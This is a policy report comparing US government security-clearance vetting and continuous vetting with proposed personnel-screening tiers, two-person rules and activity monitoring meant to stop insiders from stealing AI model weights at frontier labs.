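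About 80% of people who undergo federal vetting start work before it ends, after a preliminary determination, which is a quick decision based on a few informative checks. Only about half of agencies supplied data for that estimate. From April to June 2026, preliminary determinations took an average of 11 days at the moderate level and 24 at the high level. People still need at least temporary eligibility to see classified files. DCSA may grant this for up to a year if it has found nothing adverse, so someone with Nadia's debts might have to wait for the full decision.

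DCSA hopes AI will shorten the wait. In *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* (DiMolfetta, 2026), an official describes using it for very small decisions that then go to a human. Average waits from the same months are still measured in weeks.

Cost is a much smaller obstacle than delay. The Pentagon pays $6,240 for a Tier 5 case, including adjudication. Nadia's foreign relatives would add $990 for enquiries abroad and $74 for a screening of foreign risks, for a total of $7,304. If the example lab could buy the basic Tier 5 investigation for all 200 people who can reach its weights, it would pay about $1.2 million, at $5,890 each. That is tiny beside the cost of training a frontier model. An eight-month wait for each new researcher would hurt the lab far more, which supports Thiergart's view that the American process is too slow for the industry.

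### Citizens and non-citizens

Only US citizens can obtain an ordinary clearance under Executive Order 12968, published in the Federal Register as *Access to Classified Information* (1995). A second nationality does not disqualify a citizen unless it creates a conflict with US interests or the person tries to hide it.

The narrow exception for non-citizens is the Limited Access Authorization. DCSA or another responsible agency can grant one when a specific government contract urgently needs someone's rare skills and no suitable citizen is readily available. A senior official must approve the request, and investigators must be able to examine the previous ten years of the person's life. A French radar specialist, for example, might see Secret files on one project if the United States would be willing to share those files with France. The specialist could not see Top Secret files, intelligence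 reports or nuclear weapons data, or receive temporary eligibility while waiting.

At the example AI lab, this rule would exclude nearly all the staff with access to model weights in London and Paris and many of those in San Francisco, however trustworthy they were. Citizenship is quick to verify and makes an applicant's past easier to investigate, but it is a crude guide to loyalty. Ana Montes, for example, who spied for Cuba while working in US intelligence, was an American citizen.

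### Appeals and the courts

Suppose the adjudicator refuses Nadia a clearance. Under the executive order, she must receive a written explanation that is as detailed as national security permits, and she can ask for the documents it is based on. She may hire a lawyer at her own expense, reply in writing and request a review. If the review upholds the refusal, she can appeal to a panel of at least three people, two of them from outside the security field. She must also have a chance to appear in person at some point. Employees of defence contractors can usually have a hearing before an administrative judge as well.

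The order also allows exceptions to these protections. The head of an agency can personally decide an appeal, or certify that a particular step cannot take place because it would reveal classified information. No one can challenge that certification under the order. Nadia has no appeal if officials withdraw a temporary clearance or decide that her job no longer requires access.

Courts offer little further help, mainly because of *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988). Thomas Egan worked at a submarine base in Washington State. The Navy refused him a clearance over his criminal record, including convictions he had not disclosed, and then dismissed him because his job required one. He appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which reviews dismissals of federal employees. The Supreme Court held that the board could check whether the Navy had followed the proper steps, but could not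 decide whether the refusal was justified.

The Court reasoned that the Constitution gives the President, as commander in chief, control over access to national secrets, and that no one has a right to a clearance. It also reasoned that a clearance decision is a prediction about how someone will behave, and that an outside body is poorly placed to judge how much risk an agency should accept. As a result, courts have limited oversight of clearances, according to Open Casebook, a collection of legal teaching materials. Congress also has a say in the process. In a 1994 statute, available in the official govinfo collection, it ordered the President to establish procedures for access.

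The practical argument would also apply to a frontier AI company, since its security staff know its systems better than any judge, but the constitutional argument would not, because a company cannot invoke presidential authority when it rejects an employee.

### What depends on state power

A company can copy the government's grading of positions, its list of security concerns and its whole-person test, but much of the rest works only with government backing.

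**Records.** Before she gains access, Nadia must consent in writing to let investigators see her financial records, credit reports and records of foreign travel. The consent lasts until three years after her access ends. Officials may use it only if they have grounds to suspect her of leaking to a foreign power, she shows signs of excessive debt or unexplained wealth, or she had the opportunity to leak information known to have reached a foreign power. They can also ask the Treasury to search its databases of large cash transactions, foreign bank accounts and suspected money laundering. A company can ask its staff to sign a consent form, but it can't have those databases searched.

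**Penalties for lying.** A deliberate false statement on Standard Form 86 is a federal crime, as HonestMOS's *Security Clearance Adjudicative Guidelines* warns military readers, and can bring up to five years in prison. Someone who lies on a private employer's questionnaire usually risks only the job. The threat of prison probably won't deter a trained spy, but it gives ordinary applicants a strong reason to disclose an embarrassing relative or an unpaid debt.

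Investigators can search the FBI's files, and adjudicators can use classified counterintelligence reports. These records offer the best chance of exposing a planted applicant who uses their real identity, but only if an intelligence service already knows something about the applicant or their contacts. A company would see none of this material, even if an agency held a report about someone the company was about to hire.

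The eCFR defines classified information as information that the government has designated as needing protection. According to the executive order in Open Casebook's *Government Control of Technical Information*, only the President, the Vice President, agency heads and officials with delegated authority can make the initial designation. The government must also own or control the information, or it must have been produced by or for the government. Model weights that a company trains with its own money and keeps for itself do not ordinarily meet that test, even if a thief could do great harm with them.

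## Grading jobs by access and checking people before they get it

An AI company can grade its jobs as the US government grades its posts, by how much damage the person in each job could do. For the company, the main concern is theft of the weights. It can then group jobs with similar access into access tiers and vet everyone in a tier to the same depth.

Job titles are a poor guide to access. Two infrastructure engineers at the example lab could have the same title, but one maintains the public website and the other maintains the server that controls who can open the weight store. The second could give herself or anyone else a copy of the model.

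It is better to start from the assets that need protection. Luis Cosio, who co-wrote the SL5 Standard, described this approach in an online comment under the username luiscosio. A lab labels its assets, such as weights, training data and deployment settings, by sensitivity. The label determines who may reach the asset, where it may run and what the lab logs. To grade a job, the company can look for the most sensitive asset that the jobholder could copy, alter or unlock, including by changing someone's permissions.

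### The SL5 Standard's five sensitivity levels

The SL5 Standard, a draft that Thiergart and colleagues published in March 2026, applies this idea to labs that want to withstand attacks by the most capable states. It adds stricter instructions to a catalogue of security controls from NIST, the US standards agency. Most of its rules on staff are in the sections on programme management and personnel security.

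Under the draft, a company assigns every position one of five sensitivity levels, from SenL-1 to SenL-5. The level depends on the position's access to critical security infrastructure and to "covered models", which are models the company has decided need SL5 protection. SenL-1 is for ordinary corporate access, and SenL-5 is for the custodians of weights. The company reviews each position's level once a year and whenever its duties or access change significantly. A companion document, *The Sensitivity Levels Framework* (2025), gives the detailed definitions and the criteria for accepting or refusing people.

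| Level | Checks before access | Monitoring afterwards | What the employee agrees to |
|---|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 | Background questionnaire and baseline checks | Periodic criminal record checks and account audits | Confidentiality; acknowledges monitoring |
| SenL-2 | Questionnaire and somewhat deeper checks | As for SenL-1 | As for SenL-1 |
| SenL-3 | Questionnaire and deeper checks again | Closer than SenL-2 | Also reports foreign contacts and accepts limits on second jobs |
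| SenL-4 | Adds interviews with the employee and with referees | Closer than SenL-3 | Also gives notice of travel and acknowledges the two-person rule |
| SenL-5 | Interviews, as for SenL-4 | Intensive monitoring of work on isolated systems | Also follows special rules for custodians and accepts restrictions after leaving |

The questionnaire is a "Private SF-86", modelled on the form that clearance applicants fill in. The company checks the answers against whatever private sources it can lawfully use. The draft requires the questionnaire at all five levels, so the example lab would hold files on the private lives of 4,000 employees, including 2,800 who can't even query an unreleased model. A foreign intelligence service could use those files to choose whom to bribe or blackmail. RAND notes that hackers used credentials stolen from a subcontractor to breach the US Office of Personnel Management,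 which held background files on federal staff. A company would do better to require the questionnaire only at its highest levels.

The company repeats the screening every 18 months at SenL-1 and every 13 months at SenL-5. It also rescreens people who move to a higher level or whose monitoring raises a concern. The two intervals differ by only five months, and even custodians would be rescreened less than half as often as under the six-monthly screening in RAND's 2024 report.

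The duties are also lighter than those of people with government clearances. An engineer at SenL-4 who plans a week in Shanghai has to notify the company. ODNI's *Security Executive Agent Directive (SEAD) 3*, which sets out what cleared people must report, would normally require her to submit an itinerary and get approval first. She could take an unplanned day trip to Canada or Mexico without prior approval, but would have to report it within five business days.

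### Two people for every dangerous action

As well as vetting custodians, the draft requires dual authorisation, so a sensitive command works only if two authorised people approve it. For operations on weights, at least one approver must be a SenL-5 custodian. Software should enforce the rule, for example by splitting a cryptographic key so that neither person holds all of it.

Under dual authorisation, a foreign service that wants the weights must recruit two employees, or recruit one and deceive another, and either might report the approach. The rule also protects against an employee who decides to steal the weights unprompted, because that person would have to find an accomplice among colleagues.

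The rule fails if the second person approves requests without reading them. Staff can also easily defeat a control by doing a colleague a favour, as when someone scanned Linwei Ding's badge at Google's door while he was in China. NIST suggests rotating approvers so that the same pair does not fall into routine approval or collusion. Thiergart and colleagues call for double doors with sensors that let one person through at a time, to stop people sharing badges or following each other in.

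The "Red Zones" behind those doors are hardened rooms that contain every system with network access to covered models and other protected secrets. Two authorised people must be present at all times, and only SenL-5 holders may enter without an escort.

Keeping two people in one room around the clock takes 336 working hours a week. That is 8.4 people at 40 hours each, or about 11 if leave, illness and training take up a fifth of their time. If the 20 people whom RAND's 2024 report would allow to copy weights also had to staff the rooms, they could cover one of the example lab's three sites around the clock, but not all three. The lab should therefore keep its weights at one site.

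The escort rule is harder to make practical. Red Zones contain the entire protected research network as well as the weights, and even a SenL-4 employee needs a SenL-5 holder with them at all times. If the example lab's unreleased models were covered, the 1,000 people who query them would have to work in Red Zones. Even if one custodian could escort ten people at once, the lab would need 100 custodians. The alternative, promoting most researchers to SenL-5, would defeat the purpose of having grades. A later version of the standard will probably need a lighter rule for rooms where nobody can reach the weights themselves.

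### Why know-how needs wider vetting

A company can keep its weights on a few servers and count the people who can reach them, but it can't do this with know-how, which is spread across code, documents, chat messages and people's memories. RAND's 2026 report on protecting such knowledge describes a fictional researcher, Dr Chen, who asks a colleague how a training method depends on the data. The colleague pastes the full recipe into a chat channel that dozens of employees can see, and she downloads it to her laptop. A thief could then get a method worth hundreds of millions of dollars in computing costs by breaking into any one of those employees' accounts.

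A glance at a screen can be enough to reveal sensitive information. RAND cites 2016 experiments in which hired hackers visited 46 companies in eight countries and tried to read sensitive information in the workplace. They succeeded in 91% of attempts. Vetting only the people with access to the weights would therefore miss most of those who could give away know-how.

The 2026 report sets five levels of protection for know-how, building on RAND's earlier levels for weights. Each level includes the measures from the levels below it. The levels describe how strong an attacker the whole organisation can resist, whereas the SL5 draft's sensitivity levels grade individual jobs.

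| Level of protection for know-how | Main new measures for staff |
|---|---|
| 1 | Confidentiality agreements that explicitly cover know-how |
| 2 | Security training; a formal exit process for leavers; protection for whistleblowers; sharing only with teams that need the information |
| 3 | Background screening for the relevant jobs; random spot checks; behavioural monitoring; named access lists for each area of research |
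| 4 | Two-person access to the most sensitive know-how; advance approval of travel; disclosure of relationships that could expose someone to pressure; compulsory holidays and job rotation; searches on leaving secure areas |
| 5 | Government clearance or an equivalent check; no remote work; no one works in more than one of the most sensitive areas; possibly housing on site |

Background screening starts at level 3, for security staff and for jobs such as research that involves a lot of sensitive know-how. Level 4 measures are much more intrusive. For instance, staff need advance approval to travel, as people with government clearances do, whereas under the SL5 draft they would only have to give notice. Compulsory holidays are a practice from banking, used because a substitute who does someone's job for two weeks may notice what that person has been hiding.

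Level 5 limits access to people whom a single country has cleared or vetted in an equivalent way. The example lab would have to exclude most staff in its London and Paris offices from its best ideas, or move the work.

RAND relies more on compartments than on vetting. A compartment is a set of secrets, such as the methods for preparing training data, that only a named group may see. If a foreign service plants an employee who passes every check, compartments limit what that person can take. RAND admits that such agents are still hard to detect and that even government clearance is an imperfect defence against them.

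Compartments also slow down research, because good ideas often come from combining knowledge from different areas. RAND's experts disagreed about whether the extra security was worth the slowdown. Only one of the 20 participants in its workshop was listed as an expert in AI research, so the people whose work would slow down most had little say. A company can choose different security levels for different assets. RAND gives the example of one that protects its weights at level 4 and its know-how at level 2.

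### What the companies say they do

AI companies have said more in public about access controls than about background checks. Anthropic told the *Financial Times* that it runs strict personnel vetting, access controls and insider-risk monitoring, according to *OpenAI reportedly hires from the CIA as foreign spies target AI labs* (Constantin, 2026). The reported statement does not specify which checks the vetting includes, who undergoes them or how many people fail.

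Anthropic's statements about weights are more specific. *Activating ASL3 Protections*, published in May 2025, announced more than 100 security controls, including authorisation by two people for access to weights. But in its policy at the time, Anthropic promised protection only against "basic" insiders and left sophisticated or state-compromised ones out of scope, according to a passage quoted in the forum post *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*. The policy defined a basic insider as someone without even temporary access to the systems that process weights, so the promise did not cover the employees best placed to steal them.

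Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaced that text. In it, Anthropic says it will maintain or improve its existing protections, and recommends stronger ones for the whole industry once AI can automate AI research. These controls should restrict all employees and contractors, including the chief executive and the most privileged engineers, so that even a malicious insider could not use a model to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following these recommendations on its own.

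Much of what is known about other companies is about their buildings. Constantin cites a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI uses turnstiles and "tented spaces" to close off parts of its offices, and keeps private and public meeting rooms in separate areas with different access rules. If those measures were in place in September 2026, they did not keep a recording device out of an executive conference room. Meta's Superintelligence Lab occupies a building in Menlo Park that other staff cannot enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit.

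Google DeepMind does not appear to have published a separate account of how it vets staff. Its parent company, Google, belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that also includes OpenAI and Anthropic. The Forum's *Issue Brief* on basic security practices recommends giving people the least access they need, requiring two or more administrators for critical tasks, keeping permission records up to date and monitoring for unusual behaviour. It does not mention background checks, even in its advice on insider threats.

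Outsiders cannot judge from such statements whether the companies vet their staff well or badly. The companies have good reasons to withhold details, which would tell a spy what checks to prepare for. An employer who wants a model to copy will find more detail in the SL5 draft and RAND's reports.

### Tiers for the example lab

The example lab can manage with three tiers. No published source gives prices or waiting times for vetting at AI companies, so the figures in this table are assumptions. The Pentagon's vetting agency charges $1,139 for an interview with the employee and $1,272 for three with acquaintances. The cost for the highest tier is based on those charges, which leaves about $600 for record checks and the decision.

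| Tier | Staff | Checks before access | Cost per person | Delay | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General: no access to unreleased models | 2,800 | Face matched to original identity documents; right to work; qualifications and recent jobs; criminal record where lawful | $100 | 1 week | $280,000 |
| Model users: can query unreleased models | 1,000 | General checks, plus a ten-year work history, calls to two former managers and a declaration of outside work | $400 | 2 weeks | $400,000 |
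| Weights: can reach weights or the systems that guard them | 200 | Model-user checks, plus questions about debts and foreign contacts where lawful, an interview, three interviews with acquaintances and a decision by two reviewers | $3,000 | 6 weeks | $600,000 |

The total is $1.28 million. Giving all 4,000 people the highest tier's checks would cost $12 million, and most of the extra money would go toward checking people who can't reach anything worth stealing.

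The identity check is strict even in the general tier, because someone using a false name can take a low-access job and later apply for one with more access.

The delay from vetting matters more than its cost. If 40 people a year join the weights tier and each waits six weeks, the lab loses up to 240 weeks of work, about four and a half years. It can avoid most of this by letting new staff start as model users after two weeks, while the longer checks continue. The SL5 draft also allows provisional access if the company adds other safeguards in the meantime. For weights, the simplest safeguard is to have a fully vetted colleague perform any operation the newcomer needs.

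Some model users should also have the deeper checks, because a researcher who designed the lab's best training method could give a rival something very valuable without access to the weights. If 100 of the 1,000 model users have such knowledge, giving them the deeper checks would cost an extra $260,000.

### Fewer people before deeper checks

Before it vets the 200 people in the weights tier, the lab should ask how many of them need to be there. If they are all equally likely to steal, removing half of them from the tier halves the expected number of thefts. Screening would have to identify half of all future thieves to achieve the same result. Removing access also works against people who, like Ding, start stealing years after they join.

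Suppose a review finds that 40 of the 200 people with access haven't used it for three months, so the lab removes it. Another 90 are researchers who run experiments on the weights but don't need a copy, so the lab moves them to the restricted interface that RAND recommends. That leaves 70 people who can work with the weights directly, make copies or change the limits. RAND's 2024 caps on direct access and copying also add up to 70.

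The smaller group makes deeper vetting affordable. Giving the 130 people who left it only the model-user checks would cost $52,000. The remaining $548,000 of the original budget comes to about $7,800 for each of the other 70, more than the $6,240 the Pentagon pays for a standard Top Secret case. The lab could spend the money on longer interviews or an outside investigator.

Giving too few people access would create other problems. A foreign intelligence service would have fewer people to study and may find it easier to work out who matters. Tired custodians on constant call may approve requests carelessly, and the two-person rule needs about 11 people for each site that runs around the clock. Researchers who lose access also keep the know-how they already have, such as the training recipe.

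### Where grading fails

A grading scheme depends on the company's list of who can reach what, which often leaves people out. Contractors are an obvious gap because another employer hired them. RAND describes a civilian contractor for the US Navy who removed and resold computers and hard drives. The SL5 draft gives outside developers their own sensitivity levels and requires escorts for visiting suppliers in Red Zones. The example lab could write the same checks into its contracts, but it would still have to trust the contractor to carry them out honestly or repeat them itself.

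Administrators tend to be graded too low because their work looks like routine maintenance. Someone who manages backups may never open a model, but a backup of the weights is as useful to a thief as the original. The same applies to the people who run the vetting. A corrupt security officer could approve a planted applicant or erase an alert, so the lab should put its security team in the highest tier.

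Executives, by contrast, can get access they don't need because they are senior. A chief executive has no reason to hold a copy of the weights, and may be a better target for blackmail than any engineer. Executives can also pressure subordinates to make an exception. If a manager and their assistant count as two approvers, the second approval adds very little protection, so the lab should choose approvers who don't report to each other.

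The number of people with access also grows if the lab never removes old permissions. Suppose one in ten of the 200 people in the weights tier changes jobs each year, and the lab gives each replacement access. After three years, 260 people can reach the weights, and 60 of them no longer need to. An annual review would catch most of these permissions. A better remedy is access that expires automatically after a set time, because it doesn't depend on anyone remembering to remove it. RAND recommends this for administrator access from level 3 of its know-how scheme.

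The companies' own AI tools create a newer gap. An internal coding assistant often has broad access to the company's code, and RAND warns that it may reveal restricted information to employees who aren't allowed to see it. Someone in the general tier could learn a secret by asking for help with a bug. The assistant should be able to read only what its user may read. Otherwise, the company would have to vet every user as if they could open every file the assistant can.

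## Checking people after they are hired

Linwei Ding began to copy Google's files about three years after the company hired him. An employer can notice such a change in behavior only by checking employees again after they are hired. For decades, the US government rechecked clearance holders on a fixed schedule. It has now replaced that schedule with automated searches that continue for as long as a person holds a clearance.

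### Why the government dropped the fixed schedule

Under the old system, investigators re-examined Top Secret clearance holders every five years and Secret clearance holders every ten (FEDmanager, *Continuous Vetting For All DOD Security Clearance Holders*). By 2017, backlogs had stretched the Top Secret interval to six years (Jones, 2026, *Trusted Workforce 2.0 and NBIS*). Someone who went bankrupt a year after an investigation could keep access to secrets for years before an official asked about it.

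The 960th Cyberspace Wing's *All DOD Personnel Now Receive Continuous Security Vetting* describes an early success of continuous vetting. The Pentagon's vetting agency, DCSA, received an alert about an arrest warrant for attempted murder and felony assault one day after the incident. Its staff confirmed the alert and told the person's security manager and the police. The police arrested the person, who lost access five and a half years before their next scheduled investigation.

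The change from periodic reinvestigation to continuous vetting took about a decade. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) took a first step in October 2016, but a year later GAO found that ODNI had no plans for measuring whether the programme worked. A presidential order still requires periodic reinvestigation, but Jones explains that since 2020 officials have treated enrolment in continuous vetting as meeting that requirement. At the end of June 2026, DCSA stopped offering scheduled reinvestigations, with a few exceptions. Agencies requested 7,716 of them in the first three months of 2025 and only 73 from April to June 2026, according to the Performance Accountability Council.

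Parts of the old system remain. DCSA's *Industry Continuous Vetting Guidance* (2026) requires contractors' staff to submit an updated questionnaire every five years. The Department of Energy's representative told NISPPAC (2026), a committee of officials and contractors, that the department still reinvestigates people, but only after an alert or other questionable information.

### From a record to a decision

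Nadia, the invented engineer with credit card debt, agreed to continuous checks when she signed her clearance questionnaire. She can opt out, but then her agency cannot renew her eligibility. ODNI's *Continuous Evaluation Frequently Asked Questions* (2020) lists seven kinds of record the checks cover: clearance status, terrorism, foreign travel, suspicious financial activity, crime, credit reports and commercial collections of public records. The checks do not cover social media.

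Suppose that three years after Nadia gets her clearance, the system finds a bankruptcy filing under her name. Software applies standard rules to decide whether the record matters, then alerts security staff at her agency. Different people can share a name, so Security Executive Agent Directive 6 requires investigators to make "reasonably exhaustive efforts" to verify that a damaging record belongs to the right person. If the birth date on the filing isn't Nadia's, they can close the case.

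If the bankruptcy is hers, officials review it under the same 13 guidelines they used for her original clearance. They may ask her to explain it or order a further investigation. They cannot take away her access based on the alert alone.

Arrests are easier to match because the FBI's Rap Back service keeps a person's fingerprints and reports changes to their criminal record in real time. DCSA (2026) planned to extend the service from a pilot group to the wider contractor workforce starting in April 2026.

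Officials first called these automated searches continuous evaluation, and ODNI's *Privacy Act of 1974; System of Records* (2024) still uses that name. Continuous vetting is the wider programme. It adds checks by the person's own agency, which can include monitoring computer use, according to *Continuous Vetting vs. Continuous Evaluation*, an article on a recruitment site for cleared staff.

### What the alerts have achieved

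By June 2026, 78% of the people the government vets were enrolled in continuous vetting, up from 72% the previous summer. Those in national security posts were already enrolled, but only 54% of people in public trust posts were. The Performance Accountability Council expects to enrol everyone by September 2028. DCSA continuously vetted about 4.18 million people in fiscal year 2025. *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting* (Jamison, 2026) reports that about 948,000 contractor employees are now enrolled.

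For every 100 people enrolled, the system produces about 1.13 new actionable alerts a quarter, according to an earlier Performance Accountability Council report. "Actionable" means the alert contains new information that officials need to review. At that rate, the system would produce about 47,000 of these alerts a quarter for 4.18 million people.

GAO reported that alerts requiring review rose from about 30,000 a quarter in fiscal year 2023 to more than 100,000 in the spring of 2025. Jones, who measured the bars on an official chart, estimates that actionable alerts peaked near 125,000 that summer and fell to about 50,000 in the next quarter. The Council has not explained the fall, but a change in the rules or the counting is a more likely cause than a large improvement in the behavior of millions of people within three months.

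Jamison reports that the Department of Homeland Security handled more than 500,000 alerts in one quarter and took an average of 13 days to review them. The department's count presumably includes many minor items that DCSA's leaves out. The department rated 92% of its alerts low-risk, 6% medium-risk and 2%, or about 10,000, high-risk.

Figures on confirmed problems are much scarcer. The closest substitute is the number of alerts awaiting a follow-up investigation, which rose from 9,000 to 27,000 between April and June 2026, according to the Performance Accountability Council. That number reflects delays as well as real problems. The Council's progress reports do not include the share of alerts that concerned the wrong person or the share that led to someone losing access.

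DCSA estimates that continuous vetting reveals problems three years earlier for high-risk posts and seven years earlier for moderate-risk posts. If problems arise at random times, the average wait for the next periodic check is half the interval between checks. That is three years on the six-year cycle for high-risk posts, so the first estimate is plausible. The average wait is five years on the ten-year cycle for moderate-risk posts, so a gain of seven years makes sense only if problems cluster soon after an investigation or if many reinvestigations ran late.

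Even when officials learn of something seven years sooner, it is something already on record, such as an arrest or an unpaid debt. None of these figures measures how many leaks or thefts the programme has prevented. ODNI writes that there is "no guarantee" that such checks can stop malicious insiders from disclosing secrets.

### The delayed computer system

The searches still run on old computer systems. The Pentagon began building a replacement, National Background Investigation Services (NBIS), in 2016, a year after the breaches at the Office of Personnel Management compromised vetting files on more than 22 million people. The Pentagon planned to finish in 2019, missed that deadline and several others, and paused the work in early 2024 to rethink it.

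GAO told Congress in February 2026 that the Pentagon had spent $2.4 billion on NBIS and the old systems by the end of fiscal year 2024, and expected to spend another $2.2 billion by 2031. GAO judged the new cost estimate reliable but not the schedule. Managers had not identified which tasks would delay the whole project if they ran late, or analysed the risks to the overall schedule. Programme officials replied that they develop software in short, adjustable steps, and that a fixed chain of critical tasks would misrepresent their work. But at least 46% of the milestones that depend on NBIS slipped between April 2025 and January 2026, which weakens that defence.

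A third of the agencies that GAO surveyed said the delays had disrupted continuous vetting. The next version of the programme, which depends on new functions in NBIS, won't reach people in national security posts until fiscal year 2028. The Performance Accountability Council rates the government's progress on managing personnel risk as "Poor".

Contractors also complain about slow reviews. According to Jamison, LaToya Coleman of the defence contractor MANTECH said that unresolved alerts had kept some employees from moving to new jobs. DCSA has had trouble contacting some of the people concerned.

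An AI company would find alerts far easier to handle. At the government's rate, the 200 people at the example lab who can reach weights would generate about nine actionable alerts a year, and all 4,000 staff about 180. One or two investigators could track these with ordinary office software and talk to each employee the same day. The lab would have more trouble getting the records needed to produce the alerts.

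### What cleared people must report themselves

Automated searches can't find a friendship or a bribe offered in person. The Director of National Intelligence, as Security Executive Agent, therefore requires people with clearances to report certain events in their own lives. Directive 3 lists these events, and people with higher levels of access must report more of them (Security Executive Agent, 2017).

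Everyone with a clearance must report private foreign travel, any unofficial contact with a foreign intelligence service, and continuing relationships with foreign nationals that involve affection or personal obligation, but not casual contact with foreign nationals. People with Secret clearances must also report arrests, bankruptcy, debts more than 120 days overdue, treatment for alcohol or drug problems, and any attempt to coax or blackmail them into revealing secrets. People with Top Secret clearances must report all of this, plus foreign business, property and bank accounts, marriage, a new live-in partner, and any unusual gain of $10,000 or more.

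Cleared staff must also report colleagues who show warning signs, including refusal to follow security rules, unexplained wealth, heavy debt, drug use and misuse of government computers. Anyone who fails to report can lose their clearance.

Automated alerts are more useful when staff also report problems honestly. If Nadia tells her security officer about a missed payment and the credit alert arrives a month later, the alert confirms her report. The officer has to consider her honesty as well as her finances if she said nothing before the alert arrived.

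These rules would have covered much of what happened in the AI cases. With a Top Secret clearance, Ding would have had to report his role in a Chinese start-up, and Xuechen Li would probably have had to report his $7 million share sale. A thief may not report, but the duty would still have helped Google, because it could have dismissed Ding for the undeclared role without first proving that he had stolen anything.

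A company can't copy the list word for word. Engineers who receive part of their pay in shares often make more than $10,000 from a sale, so that threshold would overwhelm a security team with harmless reports. A French researcher in the example lab's Paris office would have to report close relationships with French people, because Directive 3 counts everyone who isn't American as foreign. It would be better to base reporting on conduct, so that staff report an outsider of any nationality who asks about access to the models, offers money or a second job, or makes a threat.

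Treating people leniently when they come forward early would also protect against coercion. A recruiter who threatens to expose an employee's first small breach has little leverage if the employee knows the company will forgive it when they report it promptly.

### Jack Teixeira and the warnings nobody passed on

Jack Teixeira was a 21-year-old airman who did IT work for the 102nd Intelligence Wing, an Air National Guard unit in Massachusetts. In April 2023, federal agents arrested him for sharing top-secret documents, including intelligence on the war in Ukraine, with a group on the chat platform Discord. He pleaded guilty, and a judge sentenced him to 15 years in prison.

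The Pentagon had by then enrolled all 3.6 million of its clearance holders in continuous vetting, so he was presumably among them. The leak created no court record, debt or border crossing for the searches to find, and the searches did not cover social media.

The Air Force Inspector General's *Report of Investigation (S9691)* (2023) found that members of his unit knew of as many as four incidents of questionable behaviour, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *USAF Report Faults Lax Security Culture*. They had seen him seek out intelligence that he did not need for his job. According to The Independent, the acts that his supervisors should have reported took place between July 2022 and January 2023, so the first came about nine months before his arrest.

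Three people knew they had a duty to report Jack Teixeira's behavior but deliberately did not, according to the Inspector General, quoted in Task & Purpose. Some feared that security officials would overreact. Investigators found no evidence that his supervisors knew he was sharing documents, Stars and Stripes (2023) reports. The supervisors thought he was too curious, which was easier to excuse than leaking. The Air Force later disciplined 15 people, from a staff sergeant to a colonel.

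The unit already had the information it needed, which is strong evidence that more data would not solve everything. The weak point was the step between noticing and reporting. A company can make that step easier by letting staff go to the security team without their manager's approval. It can also promise a mild first response, such as a conversation and a temporary limit on access, because people will be reluctant to report a colleague if they expect a single report to end that person's career.

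### What a private employer can copy

A company can buy only some of the seven kinds of record that the government searches. Commercial firms sell credit reports, court filings and some criminal records, and can repeat a search regularly, although the law restricts when an employer may use the results. The other kinds are mainly in government databases, and private employers usually can't enrol their staff in Rap Back.

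Michael Evanoff, chief security officer at the security company Verkada and a former US assistant secretary of state, advises companies whose work affects national security to repeat financial checks after hiring. He also recommends social media reviews and, if necessary, polygraph tests, according to the Chinese business news site Huxiu (*年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家*, 2026). Regular financial checks are most useful for spotting employees whom an outsider could bribe.

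A company can partly replace the missing travel records with its own. Work laptops show roughly where someone logs in, and badge readers record when a badge opens a door. If Google had compared the two automatically, it might have noticed that Ding's badge was used to enter an American office while he was working in China.

A company can easily copy self-reporting and supervisors' observations by writing both into its contracts and training managers to recognise the relevant signs. It should probably leave out Directive 3's duty to report a colleague's apparent mental health problems, because that duty could discourage people from seeking treatment.

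**Activity monitoring** is the measure a company can copy most fully, because it owns the systems. Monitoring relies mainly on three kinds of software. One gathers security logs from across the company in one place, another scans for sensitive data leaving the company, and a third builds a profile of each person's usual behaviour and flags departures from it. For example, if an engineer normally reads two gigabytes a day from the weight store and one night reads 400, the third kind should raise an alert within minutes.

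A careful thief would copy the weights slowly enough to avoid setting off an alarm. If the alarm sounds at ten gigabytes a day, someone who stays just below that limit can take a one-terabyte model in a little over 100 days, or a version compressed to a tenth of the size in about ten. The lab should therefore also limit the total that each person moves in a month or a year. Administrators may be able to delete the logs of their own actions, so the lab can send copies of the logs to a separate system that they cannot alter.

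### The labs' new investigators

AI companies are hiring people to do this work. Revelio Labs, a company that analyses recruitment data, counted nine insider-risk recruitments at Anthropic in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 33 in 2026. At OpenAI the number rose from nine in 2025 to 22 in 2026.

These figures come from Huxiu's account of Revelio's work. The Chinese word Huxiu uses could mean either people hired or jobs advertised, and its summary assigns Anthropic's nine to 2023 instead of 2024. The growth is large on either reading, but it started from a very low base and measures effort rather than success.

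In early 2024 OpenAI advertised for an insider-risk investigator with at least three years' experience, at $140,000 to $275,000 a year. More recently it advertised for a senior investigator with at least eight years' experience and a US government clearance, at a base salary of $230,400 to $500,000. Anthropic's internal risk investigators handle technical alerts, look into outside threats to employees and conduct sensitive interviews. Anthropic has recruited for such roles from US intelligence, according to Constantin. In August 2025 OpenAI appointed an FBI veteran of nearly 24 years as its head of corporate security.

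Both companies want investigators who can use the three kinds of monitoring software, which suggests they rely heavily on watching their own systems, although they may also check outside records without advertising it. At $350,000 each, three investigators would cost the example lab $1.05 million a year, nearly as much as vetting all 4,000 staff once.

### Which warning comes first

Monitoring an employee's personal life can give earlier warning than monitoring the company's systems, but only for some thieves. Suppose an engineer in the example lab's weights tier gets into debt, and an outsider recruits him.

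| Week | What happens | Who or what could detect it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | He misses a loan payment | Nobody yet, unless he mentions it |
| 19 | The debt is more than 120 days overdue | A repeated credit check, or his own report |
| 22 | A "consultant" pays him for a harmless paper on the AI industry | His own report |
| 30 | He asks the internal AI assistant how the lab logs access to weights | Activity monitoring |
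| 32 | He requests a permission that his job doesn't require | Activity monitoring, or the colleague who must approve it |
| 34 | He begins to copy the file | Activity monitoring, or an automatic block on the transfer |

The credit check gives 15 weeks' warning, compared with four from the logs. But the credit alert shows only that he is behind on a loan, and hardly any employees in that position will ever steal a model. His question to the assistant is also innocent by itself. But two weeks later he requests a permission he doesn't need. Together, the question and the request suggest he is interested in the weights, and his manager can easily check whether he had a reason.

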